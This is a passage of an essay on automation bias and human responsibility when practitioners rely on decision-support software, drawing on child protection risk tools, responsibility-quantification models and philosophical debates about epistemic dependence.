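Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the software without checking easily available contrary evidence. For example, a doctor who accepts a recommended dose without opening the patient's chart could plausibly be accused of negligence. In the strong form, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the software anyway. A doctor who sees contrary evidence in the chart and still accepts the dose has treated the program as a higher authority, and Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this fails the duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high.

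Both charges apply only if the practitioner could have acted on the evidence. The caseworker who knows about the grandmother but cannot lower the family's risk level is not showing automation bias, because the software blocks the correction. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. This exclusion may well cover Wagner's hurried border guards.

Automation bias can be hard to distinguish from a lack of real power to override. Jovchevski and colleagues count the American Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, which killed three airmen, among the harms of automation bias, because the operators accepted the system's classification despite signs that it was unreliable. But Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the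 system's solution and lacked training in a highly complex system. If so, much of what looks like bias may have been a lack of time and knowledge, and the operators' responsibility was closer to nominal.

### The moral buffer

People can also defer because the software makes a decision feel less like their own. Cummings uses "moral buffer" to mean the distance a computer interface can put between people and the moral weight of their actions. Physical remoteness can create this buffer, as when someone launches a missile from 1,000 miles away, and so can a recommendation that seems to come from an authority.

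Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation. Cummings worries that overworked staff who have often seen it give good advice will begin to treat its output as the default. A doctor could then say that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

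The evidence for the buffer is mostly indirect. Cummings draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to another person. 70% refused to continue when they could see the person, compared with 35% when they could not. This supports the claim about distance, but the volunteers were obeying a human experimenter rather than software. Cummings also cites more relevant evidence from interviews with 29 computer science students, which suggested that even people who understand computers hold them partly responsible for errors, though interview answers may differ from what people feel when they sign a form.

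Wallace applies the idea to child protection and describes a less obvious way the same result can arise. A decision to remove a child depends on values, such as how to weigh family life against safety. A risk score makes that decision look like a technical finding, so practitioners can follow the procedure carefully without noticing that they are making a moral judgement.

Philip Gillingham's interviews with child protection staff in Queensland, which Wallace draws on, are the closest to direct evidence. One practitioner complained that Structured Decision Making "takes responsibility away from them (the tools made me do it)". Some staff used the tools without considering anything else, and Gillingham worried that assessment might become box-ticking. Others knew they were making moral judgements, and distinguished following the department's procedure from doing what good practice required.

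The remark about the tools is a practitioner's description of other workers. It shows that staff recognised the excuse, but not how many used it. "The tools made me do it" is also not always an excuse. A caseworker who says it is avoiding responsibility if they could have overridden the score, but is being fairly accurate if the software blocked the override.

Wallace considers the objection that most practitioners are committed professionals who can use a tool without losing their sense of responsibility. Wallace replies that commitment isn't enough, because a moral buffer can develop gradually and unnoticed, and that practitioners need colleagues to help them resist it. The reply is plausible but hard to test, because if the buffer can form unnoticed, practitioners' own reports that they feel responsible can't rule it out.

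### Why complying can be the safer choice

A practitioner may see the moral issue clearly, disagree with the tool and still comply, because they would be blamed if an override went wrong. Wallace describes an asymmetry in this blame. If a practitioner overrides a high risk rating and leaves a child at home, and the child comes to harm, people will treat the override as a mistake that caused the harm and give little thought to the tool's error rate or to chance. If the practitioner follows the tool and a child comes to harm, the organisation can say that it used the best available process and that the outcome reflects the limits of current knowledge, and the failure becomes a reason to review the algorithm.

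This argument is about how organisations and the public react, and experiments on how outsiders assign blame test parts of it. But merely expecting the asymmetry is enough to affect practitioners. Wallace says this leads them either to match the tool's assessment or to err on the side of caution, as doctors do when they practise defensive medicine.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the same pressure mathematically. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Taking the safe action when nothing is wrong causes a loss *n*, and taking the risky action when something is wrong causes a larger loss *m*. If *p* is the chance that something is wrong, the risky action is the better choice as long as *p* is no more than *n*/(*n* + *m*). If the decision-maker also suffers a personal loss *b*, but only when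 they take the risky action against the software's advice and something is wrong, the limit falls to *n*/(*n* + *m* + *b*).

The Californian caseworker's software recommends opening a case for the family with the grandmother. The caseworker may decline, but must explain why. Suppose that opening a needless case is a loss of 1 unit, counting the intrusion on the family and the staff time, and that closing the referral when a child then comes to harm is a loss of 9. The caseworker should close the referral if the chance of harm is 10% or less. After considering both the score and the grandmother, the caseworker puts the chance at 8%, and so believes the recommendation is wrong. But the caseworker also expects to be personally blamed if harm follows a decision to close, and counts that blame as a further loss of 10 units.

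| | Expected cost of opening a case | Expected cost of closing the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Without personal blame | 92% × 1 = 0.92 | 8% × 9 = 0.72 |
| With personal blame for a wrong override | 92% × 1 = 0.92 | 8% × (9 + 10) = 1.52 |

Closing the case would be better without the blame, but the blame makes the caseworker better off opening a case that they believe the family doesn't need. It lowers the limit from 10% to 5%, so the caseworker will comply while disagreeing for any family between those figures. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

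Paperwork can have the same result. If writing an explanation and defending it to a supervisor adds a loss of 0.3 units to each override, the caseworker's expected loss from closing rises from 0.72 to 1.02 even without any blame, which is again more than 0.92. This may be the more common case, since harm is rare but every override needs an explanation.

A caseworker who complies for these reasons understands the situation and has a formal power to override, so their responsibility is not simply nominal. However, the organisation made it harder for them to choose otherwise.

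McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that fear of blame makes decisions worse, because the practitioner's own knowledge no longer affects the outcome. They suggest issuing the safe recommendation less often when practitioners are afraid to go against it, or withholding the recommendation in borderline cases so that there is nothing to deviate from. Their conclusion assumes that the decision-maker combines the software's advice with their own information correctly. But practitioners often overrate their own judgement, and some extra pressure to comply could improve the decisions of those who do, depending on how good the tool is and how much information the practitioner has that the tool lacks.

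Accountability doesn't always make people defer to software. In another experiment, which Cummings reports, Skitka and colleagues told participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These participants made fewer errors of omission and commission. They had to account for their performance whether or not they had followed the automation. An agency that requires written reasons only for overrides instead encourages practitioners to agree with the software, because then they don't have to explain anything.

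### Practitioners who correct the software

For some time after Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, a software fault in the data feed gave some families a higher or lower score than the model should have produced. This allowed researchers to see what practitioners do when a score is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data on 11,802 reports to recalculate the scores and compare them with the ones staff had seen.

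Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a report that the tool had flagged. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. When the tool gave a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations tended to support their decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

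The tool changed which families the staff investigated. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that the model would have flagged, and afterwards 71%. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. The staff could still hear the allegation and look at the original records, so they had correct information even when the score was based on errors. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who have always worked with a score would do as well.

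The result is limited because the recalculated score, though better computed, is still a prediction that may be wrong about a family, and because most of the errors were small. Staff still investigated more than half of the reports that the tool had wrongly flagged. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Fear of blame would produce this pattern, since people most want to avoid missing a child in danger, but the study cannot show that it did.

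Research on race also suggests that practitioners and software can correct each other. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites a study of Allegheny County in which the tool's predictions alone would have produced racially biased decisions, and staff reduced the bias by overriding it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Staff using the tool did better than the tool alone in the first study, and better than staff working alone in the second. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change in racial disparities after Allegheny County introduced its tool.

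Some people make the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion: they reject software that is more accurate than they are, especially after seeing it make a mistake. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most studies of algorithm aversion concern forecasts, such as whether a defendant will appear in court, while most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where someone could in principle check the right answer. Child protection tools make forecasts, so findings from cockpits and radiology departments may overstate how readily caseworkers defer. Caseworkers in Douglas County hardly ever changed a decision because of a high score, which is consistent with this.

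Managers can also affect how practitioners use the tools. One practitioner Gillingham interviewed in Queensland worked with the same tools as the colleagues who reportedly blamed them, but she felt lucky in her team leaders, who had taught her to use the tools while trusting her own judgement. According to Wallace, this prompted her to keep asking questions and reading, because she knew how little experience she had.

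### When to use such tools at all

If people tend to defer to software that usually works, an organisation might do better to restrict the software than to keep telling people to stay alert. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites Zerilli and colleagues (2019) on how human judgement can weaken even when a person keeps formal authority over the decision. They call this the control problem and doubt that anyone can solve it directly. Training does little, and people remain poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails. They therefore propose that an organisation should generally not use such a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human expert at that particular task.

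The reasoning is that a tool is most dangerous when it is usually right, because people check it less but it still makes enough errors to cause harm. People keep checking a tool that is often wrong, and one that is almost never wrong makes too few errors for their complacency to matter much.

Few tools are nearly perfect at a whole decision, so Zerilli and colleagues recommend dividing decisions into parts. Software takes over the parts it does almost perfectly, and people do the rest without having to supervise the software. Their example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year. The corporation planned a system, built on 12 million past claims, that would approve simple claims automatically and send all others to staff, but could not decline a claim itself.

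They also allow an exception for tools that are plainly imperfect but have information that people lack, such as those that predict reoffending. Staff are likely to stay alert to such a tool's faults. But as it improves, they may begin to trust it too much, and nobody may notice.

The proposal is hard to apply in child protection. Zerilli and colleagues use "better than human" and "near perfect" almost interchangeably, but these are very different standards. Statistical tools often match or beat practitioners at predicting harm and still make many mistakes, because a family's future is hard for anyone to predict. Such a tool could be better than human without being near perfect, which would leave practitioners in the middle range that Zerilli and colleagues warn about. Agencies would also struggle to measure a tool's reliability, because when they remove a child from home, they never learn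 what would have happened had the child stayed.

Dividing the work can also prevent staff from correcting the software's mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues would largely bar people from interfering with the automated part, which is reasonable if the software is almost never wrong there. But a tool that is better on average can still be wrong about a family whose grandmother has just moved in, and the caseworker may be the only person who knows she has. The Allegheny staff corrected faulty scores because they had other information and the power to act on it. Under a strict division of labour, they would have had neither that information nor that power for the automated part.

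New Zealand's safeguard is also hard to copy in child protection. An insurer that wrongly approves a claim loses some money, so it can automate approvals and leave the potentially harmful decisions to people. Child protection agencies have no similarly safe decision to automate, because an unnecessary investigation can traumatise a family and a missed one can leave a child in danger.

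## Measuring how much control the practitioner has

An agency can count how often its practitioners override a tool, but the count alone doesn't show how much they determined the outcomes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a score from 0 to 1 for a person's share in decisions made with a machine. The score measures only causal responsibility, so it doesn't show who deserves blame.

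### Uncertainty as a measure of control

The score uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is before it is known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits, because a guess of "heads" will usually be right. Entropy is the sum of each possible outcome's probability *p* multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed: H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

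If an observer knows everything the software measured, worked out and recommended but still can't predict the final action, the remaining uncertainty must come from the person. Douer and Meyer divide this remaining uncertainty by the total uncertainty about the action to get the person's share. When the software gives a single recommendation *Y* and a single final action *Z* follows, that share is H(*Z*|*Y*)/H(*Z*), where H(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Z* left once *Y* is known.

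If a risk tool rates half of all families high and half low, and the practitioner can't override it, the rating determines the final level. No uncertainty about that level remains once the rating is known, so the practitioner's share of control is 0.

Now suppose the practitioner can change the level in either direction and does so for 5% of the high ratings and 5% of the low ones. The final level is still high half the time, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Once the observer knows the tool's rating, about 0.29 bits remain, so the share is about 0.29.

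Under a one-way rule like California's, the practitioner can only raise the level. Suppose they raise 10% of the low ratings. A high rating leaves no uncertainty about the final level and a low one leaves 0.47 bits, for an average of 0.23 bits. The final level is high 55% of the time, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, so the practitioner's share is about 0.24.

The practitioner changes 5% of all ratings in each of the last two cases, but the share is lower under the one-way rule because an observer knows that a high rating will stand. These shares are not the proportion of decisions the practitioner changed, and they would not be a sensible way to divide blame or damages.

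### Why a capable person can have a small share

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who makes the final decision. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the weapon's classifications are, and has separate evidence about each object. They also assumed that behaviour is stable over time, so the score isn't suitable when staff are still learning or getting tired.

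Under these assumptions, the operator's share depends mostly on how well the operator can tell targets from other objects compared with the machine. When the machine is more than twice as good, the share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. This happens even though the operator loses no authority, because a rational person follows a much better source of information. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a "human in the loop" can be a futile safeguard, and that calling such a person responsible may expose them to unjustified liability and self-blame.

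The share rises again if the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes differently. For a machine three times as good as the operator, a large enough difference between their decision thresholds raised the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. The same could happen in child protection if an agency set its tool to flag families on slight evidence and caseworkers cared more about avoiding needless intrusion.

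Because the model ignores time and effort, it also gives the operator the same share whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it. In practice the difference can matter a good deal, as it did for the Allegheny County screeners who were reluctant to change a preselected choice.

### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

People are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified the item. Half the students saw lengths with a large overlap, which gave them low ability at the task, and the rest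 saw a smaller overlap. Every student judged 100 items with a weak system and 100 with an accurate one.

The researchers calculated each group's ideal share, measured the actual share from the students' choices, and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student's ability | System | Calculated share | Observed share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
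| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction had the largest error for low-ability students with the accurate system. They overrated their ability and so kept far more control than they should have. They would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the light. A larger human share is therefore not always an improvement.

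In a second experiment, 30 low-ability students used two accurate systems, one of which raised many more false alarms to avoid missing defects. The calculated share rose from 12% with the ordinary system to 73% with the cautious one, and the observed share rose from 43% to 85%. Felt contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2.

Across the six group averages, the calculated share correlated with the observed share at 0.98, and the observed share correlated with felt contribution at 0.94. These correlations rest on only six data points, and most of the students were engineering undergraduates doing a simple task. They also learned after every item whether they had been right, which caseworkers seldom do.

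The students' sense of their contribution depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed. The ratings came from questions about how far they had relied on the system, not whether they felt answerable for a result. The students also answered a separate question about whether "a human remains responsible" when using the system. The average answer was at or above the middle of the scale in every group, even among students who thought they had contributed little. People can apparently believe both that the system did most of the work and that a human should answer for it.

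### What the score misses

A practitioner who could refuse any recommendation but always agrees scores zero, the same as one whose software blocks every override. A practitioner who reverses every recommendation also scores zero, because their decisions are just as predictable. Someone who overrides 5% of ratings at random scores 0.29, the same as someone who overrides 5% for good reasons.

The score also misses control exercised through the inputs. A caseworker who adjusts an answer to get the level they want may completely determine the outcome, but the answer becomes part of the software's information and the final level matches the software's output. An analyst could instead count the answers as the caseworker's contribution, but then a caseworker who copied a date of birth from a file would also appear to exercise control.

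An average over many decisions doesn't show who was responsible for any one of them. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore added measures for past events. If the system entirely dictated the action, as when a car brakes by itself, they set the human share of responsibility at zero. If the person chose the action, Douer and Meyer separately estimate how much of the information behind the choice came from the person and how reasonable the choice was.

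In Douer and Meyer's example, a warning system reports a danger. The chance of danger is 72% based on the warning alone, 1% based on the person's own observation alone, and 8% based on both. The combined figure is much closer to the person's estimate, so the person supplied 79% of the information. The person dismisses the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer still rate the choice as entirely reasonable, because dismissing the warning had by far the better expected result. This kind of analysis could protect a practitioner whose well-founded override ends badly, because it is based on what they knew when they made the decision.

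The measure of reasonableness also has weaknesses. It uses the person's own costs for each outcome, which may include fear of blame. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a caseworker opened a needless case because the expected cost was 0.92 units, against 1.52 for closing the referral and risking blame. On those costs, opening the case scores 1, the maximum. Without the blame, closing would cost only 0.72, and opening the case would score 0.82. The score also depends on the units. Multiplying every cost by ten would lower the 0.82 to 0.14, although the choice would be the same.

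Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead ask whether a human deciding alone would have avoided the particular harm. In their model, an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. If the human alone would have avoided the harm, responsibility goes to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging mechanism. This gives a sensible answer for the family with the grandmother, whose caseworker would have got the level right without the software. But if the AI flags a case and the human makes a mistake they would have made anyway, the human is responsible under the model, even though Qi and colleagues describe such harms as beyond the abilities of both the human and the AI. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility requires control.

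### Power that nobody uses

A practitioner's exercised control is the influence they actually have on outcomes, and their available control is the influence they could have if they chose to use it. Douer and Meyer's score measures a form of exercised control. Research on artificial agents offers a measure of available control, called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the capacity of the channel between an agent's actions and what the agent later senses. This is the most the agent could do to make a noticeable difference, regardless of what it actually does.

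Both kinds of control can be calculated for the risk tool. Here available control is the number of bits by which the practitioner could vary the final level after seeing the rating. A free choice between high and low is one bit. Under the one-way rule, the practitioner has one bit when the rating is low and none when it is high. Averaging the two cases gives half a bit.

| Override | Exercised control (share of outcome) | Available control (bits per case) |
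|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0 | 0 |
| Allowed both ways, never used | 0 | 1 |
| Allowed both ways, used on 5% of ratings | 0.29 | 1 |
| Upward only, used on 10% of low ratings | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The practitioners in the top two rows have the same score but are in very different positions. If unused power didn't count as control, practitioners could reduce their responsibility by approving everything without looking. A doctor who can refuse a dose but never checks one has control and is neglecting it.

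However, available control can be purely formal. The border guards have a full bit of available control because they are allowed to let through or stop anyone, even though they have only 12 seconds for each traveller. Unused power should therefore count only as far as the practitioner could realistically have used it in that case. Override rates are weak evidence of this, so it is more useful to look at what practitioners do when the tool is wrong and they have the means to notice, as researchers could in Allegheny County.

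Available control may also be useless for what the practitioner wants to do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that a person's realised influence can't exceed their empowerment, but also that a person with high empowerment can be unable to reach any goal they might have. California's rule creates a small version of this problem. When the tool rates the family with the grandmother high, the caseworker can leave the level alone or try to raise it to very high. If a supervisor would approve the change, the caseworker has one bit of available control, but neither option is the lower level the caseworker thinks is right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure based on how likely a person would be to achieve each of their possible goals if they tried.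 In simulations the two measures were correlated, but they ranked the same situation best only about half the time.

Neither column of the table describes a caseworker who agrees with a rating they couldn't have changed. Suppose the caseworker visits a different family, independently concludes that the risk is high, and then finds that the software has locked the rating at high. They had no alternative, but the rating is also their own judgement. Some philosophers think responsibility requires a real alternative, while others think it is enough that the person acted on their own reasons. On the second view, this caseworker may be truly responsible for the rating, while a colleague who disagreed with the same rating but signed it is only nominally responsible.

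### Three ways to put a person in the loop

A system's design also limits what a person can contribute. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify designs using a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source (here, a human), and continue with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and the power to stop the machine doesn't count.

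In the setup called trivial monitoring, the human has no real questions to answer and can only let the machine finish or stop it. In endpoint action, the human answers one real question at the end, and the answer becomes the result. In involved interaction, the human answers more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the machine goes on computing between them. A route planner, for example, might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the route with the driver from the start.

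A caseworker who can only sign or refuse to sign a finished rating is a trivial monitor, even if the signature looks important. The risk form is harder to classify, because the caseworker's answers do change the result. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a fixed list of questions is formally equivalent to one choice from a very long menu. For twenty yes-or-no questions, the menu would need more than a million options. So the form doesn't fully qualify as involved interaction, but the taxonomy does cover the caseworker's control through inputs, which Douer and Meyer's score leaves out.

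Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures by whether they arise in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They expect a trivial monitor to be especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to stop the process. Endpoint action depends entirely on how well the machine presents one decision. Involved interaction can hide the fact that a long series of exchanges hardly affects the result. These links are plausible but rest on argument and earlier literature. Nobody has measured how often each failure occurs in each design.

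Chiodo and colleagues' main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the collision. It misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds because its programming did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. They find failures in the machine, the workflow, the interface and the driver, and they class the arrangement as trivial monitoring. The label is debatable, since a driver who can steer can do more than stop the machine. But after a warning that late, the power to steer was almost useless. The driver had much more available control in the preceding seconds, when someone watching the road might have braked.

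Chiodo and colleagues recommend more involved designs but argue that these unavoidably make it harder to tell whether the human or the machine caused a bad result, because their contributions mix. The decision is easier to explain, though, because each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing and so breaks one large black box into a chain of smaller ones. With a single approval at the end, the human's contribution is easy to find but the machine's is much harder to explain.

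The trade-off is plausible for a long exchange with an opaque AI system, but calling it "unavoidable" is too strong. North Carolina's risk form takes many answers from the caseworker, yet it is easy to explain because it prints the points beside each answer. Anyone can trace an answer's effect by changing it, adding up the points again and checking whether the risk level changes. The "clear" responsibility in simpler designs can also be nominal, since the person who signs at the end may have had little control.

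## Is a practitioner responsible for harm when they had to rely on the system?

A practitioner who signs a decision may have had no way to check the information behind it. In 1998 the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people in this position are not morally responsible when a computer's error leads them to cause a disaster. The standard examples are pilots and air traffic controllers who act on wrong information from an expert system, a program that stores or generates specialist information and sometimes gives advice.

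### Van den Hoven's argument

Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets out the argument before attacking it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The user is "epistemically dependent" on the system. They have good reason to think it reliable but cannot assess its output themselves.
2. The user works in an "epistemic niche", meaning conditions that prevent them from questioning the output when they have to decide.
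3. A user in this position lacks intellectual autonomy, because they do not know the grounds for what they accept as true.
4. Without intellectual autonomy, the user cannot decide for themselves what to do or fully justify it to others. Moral autonomy partly consists in doing these things, so the user is not morally responsible for the resulting harm.

Van den Hoven calls a user who meets the first two conditions "epistemically enslaved". The idea of epistemic dependence comes from John Hardwig, who gave the example of relying on physicists about whether Einstein's theory of relativity is true. He had good reason to think that they had good reason to believe the theory, but he could not assess the physics himself.

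An epistemic niche has four features. Users cannot keep track of everything the computers are doing. They must decide quickly, without outside expert help. The system may contain errors, such as a mistaken model of the world, bugs that testing missed, or unexpected behaviour when several systems work together. As a result, users cannot question the system as they would a human expert to find out whether it deserves their trust.

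The last two steps of the argument rest on the ideal that people should think for themselves, which van den Hoven traces to Immanuel Kant in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) extends the argument to AI in government. An official who depends on such a system has no independent reasons for contesting its output, and so cannot morally justify departing from it when deciding.

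Van den Hoven's argument fits some practitioners much better than others. The call screeners in Allegheny County, who could not tell which data affected a score, come close to his niche, although they can still hear the allegation for themselves. The caseworker who knows about the grandmother is outside the niche, because this caseworker has an independent reason to think the rating is wrong and lacks only the power to change it. The argument supports the excuse "I couldn't have known", but not "I couldn't have changed it".

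### Rooksby's replies

Rooksby objects that people depend on experts like this all the time. By van den Hoven's definition, a person could be epistemically enslaved to a car mechanic, the makers of power tools or even a pair of glasses. In ordinary dependence, people already can't question the expert and already risk hidden errors, so the niche adds only time pressure. If enslavement removed responsibility, people would be responsible for much less of the harm they cause than we normally assume.

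This shows that the label is too broad. People who depend on a system can still have a good excuse, as a driver does when newly serviced brakes fail.

Van den Hoven also holds that users in a niche cannot help believing the system. Rooksby replies with a distinction from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Believing something means feeling that it is true, while accepting it means deciding to reason and act as if it were. An air traffic controller might see a plane heading for a runway that the system shows as clear. The controller may believe their own eyes but still accept the system's report, because the system is usually far more reliable and there is no time to weigh the evidence. The controller can therefore defer to the system and still think independently.

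The controller's defence is therefore that deferring was reasonable, which others can test by asking how reliable the system was, how strong the contrary evidence looked and how many seconds the controller had. These questions would be irrelevant if the defence were compulsion.

Even a user who has to accept false information may have a choice about what to do with it. Van den Hoven's 1998 paper discusses French police officers who shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly indicated that the car was stolen. Rooksby applies a test from the philosopher Ronald Milo, under which ignorance excuses an act only if the person could not reasonably have avoided the ignorance and, given that ignorance, could not have avoided the act. The officers may have had no way to know that the information was wrong. But the computer had not recommended any action, and Rooksby assumes that the officers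 had less deadly options. They must therefore answer for the shooting, though not for the false belief. This does not settle whether they also deserve blame.

A caseworker in California who receives a mistaken risk rating and has no way to spot the mistake is in a similar position. The caseworker isn't responsible for the error, but still decides whether to open a case.

### When the system gives an order

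The reply about the police depends on the user having discretion, and Rooksby concedes that some users have little or none. When an expert system's output is an order, there may be "no real choice available to the agent" because the user has no reasonable alternative to obeying.

Rooksby makes this concession in a bracketed aside, but it applies to many cases where software blocks an override. Much depends on what counts as a reasonable alternative. A caseworker who cannot lower a rating could refuse to sign or resign, but few people would call either a reasonable way to correct a form. If a doctor meets a hard stop that one call to a pharmacist can lift, the doctor has a reasonable alternative and is answerable for giving up without making the call.

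According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, Cass took a similar view in 1996 of the duties of people who use expert systems. A user who knows the field can evaluate the advice critically, so they normally have some responsibility for following it. A policy that forces them to follow the advice regardless of their own assessment undermines this responsibility, because they no longer act voluntarily. A lack of information about the circumstances also undermines it. A user who is new to the field has to make up for their ignorance by using the system's help and explanations.

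On Cass's view, the caseworker forced to disregard the grandmother has a strong excuse for the rating. But the excuse doesn't cover keeping quiet about it. The caseworker can still tell the supervisor, or a court, that the rating is wrong and why.

### A duty to prepare

Van den Hoven wanted enslaved users to keep some responsibility. His remedy builds on the political philosopher Robert Goodin's idea of a task responsibility, a duty to see to it that something happens. A "negative task responsibility" is a duty to make sure that nobody is harmed in the process. Van den Hoven adds a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure that conditions allow people to fulfil both. For example, if an official has to make correct payments on Friday, the official and relevant colleagues must do what they can before Friday to make sure this will be possible.

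Users who have to rely on a system can still be responsible for whether they examined it beforehand. They usually know in advance that they will have to rely on it under pressure. According to Sattlegger and colleagues, van den Hoven therefore requires them to inquire whether the system is acceptable before they act on its output. Their effort should be proportional to the harm they could expect if the output were wrong. A user who skipped this inquiry can't fully excuse themselves by saying they had no time to check when the decision came.

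Sattlegger and colleagues apply the idea to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to score applications for fraud risk. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, and the system approved the rest automatically. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature.

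The officials saw only the total score, not the reasons for it, and they could not choose whether to assess a flagged application. Sattlegger and colleagues hold that the officials had a meta-task responsibility to check the model and raise concerns about it, but that the model's design and the organisation undermined their ability to do so. They found no record that anyone had let the officials examine the system in advance. How free the officials were to disagree with the score is also unknown. If they had no means to check the model, their meta-task responsibility was itself nominal.

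Rooksby raises this kind of problem in general terms. Someone who feeds a dog without help, and takes a bus to buy its meat every Saturday, has to keep Saturdays free, know which bus to take and perhaps make sure the butcher will have the meat. In an organisation, other people control many of the conditions that a member needs to do their job. Rooksby argues that the duty to secure these conditions falls on the group, which can assign it to managers or monitors, and that no member acquires the whole duty just by having a job to do.

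Giving the whole duty to each employee would also demand too much. Even designers cannot guarantee that a complex system is free of errors. An employee could ask an expert to inspect it but could not assess the expert's verdict. Having every employee commission a separate inspection would also make little sense. Rooksby calls this the Demandingness Problem.

The Source of the Error Problem arises because information systems carry both computed results and information that people have entered, and users often can't tell which they are looking at. A junior employee with a duty to make sure the information is sound could therefore be responsible for detecting their superiors' mistakes, or even their lies.

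These objections are convincing against a duty to guarantee that the system works, but much less so against a duty to make proportionate inquiries. Rooksby accepts that, of the kinds of error van den Hoven lists, employees are most likely to find flaws in the system's model of the world. A form with no question about a grandmother's help has this kind of flaw, and a caseworker can notice and report it without knowing how to program. Rooksby recommends giving staff time and training for such duties, and channels such as internal ombudsmen and anonymous complaints centres. Most staff also spend part of their working day outside the niche, when they can think about how the system behaves.

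However, if the duty belongs to the group, it may be unclear who should answer for a disaster. Rooksby says this is a different sort of problem, but admits that the account works best for equals who decide together how to do a job, and is less plausible when only some members decide. Caseworkers rarely choose the tool or its rules, so giving them an equal share of the group's duty would be unfair. Their part is to report what they can see, and the people with authority over the tool have to act on those reports.

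### Power, ability and oversight

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only the person elected has the power. People can also give a computer the power to make decisions, which gives it control.

Responsibility can be nominal because the practitioner lacks either the ability to judge the system's output or the power to override it. The caseworker with the locked rating has the ability but cannot change the rating. The American judges who used risk scores they did not understand were free to override them but had little ability to judge them.

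Moor rejects the rule that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. If computers drove cars much more safely than people do, and the accident rate soared whenever people took over, there would be a persuasive moral case for not letting people take over. On this view, blocking overrides can be justified, but only with good evidence that people's overrides do more harm than the computer's mistakes.

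The evidence can take two forms, a record of past decisions and the reasons for each one. A record may be enough when decisions are clearly right or wrong, as in betting on horses. Reasons matter more when the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays. Moor's example is MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on antibiotics and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

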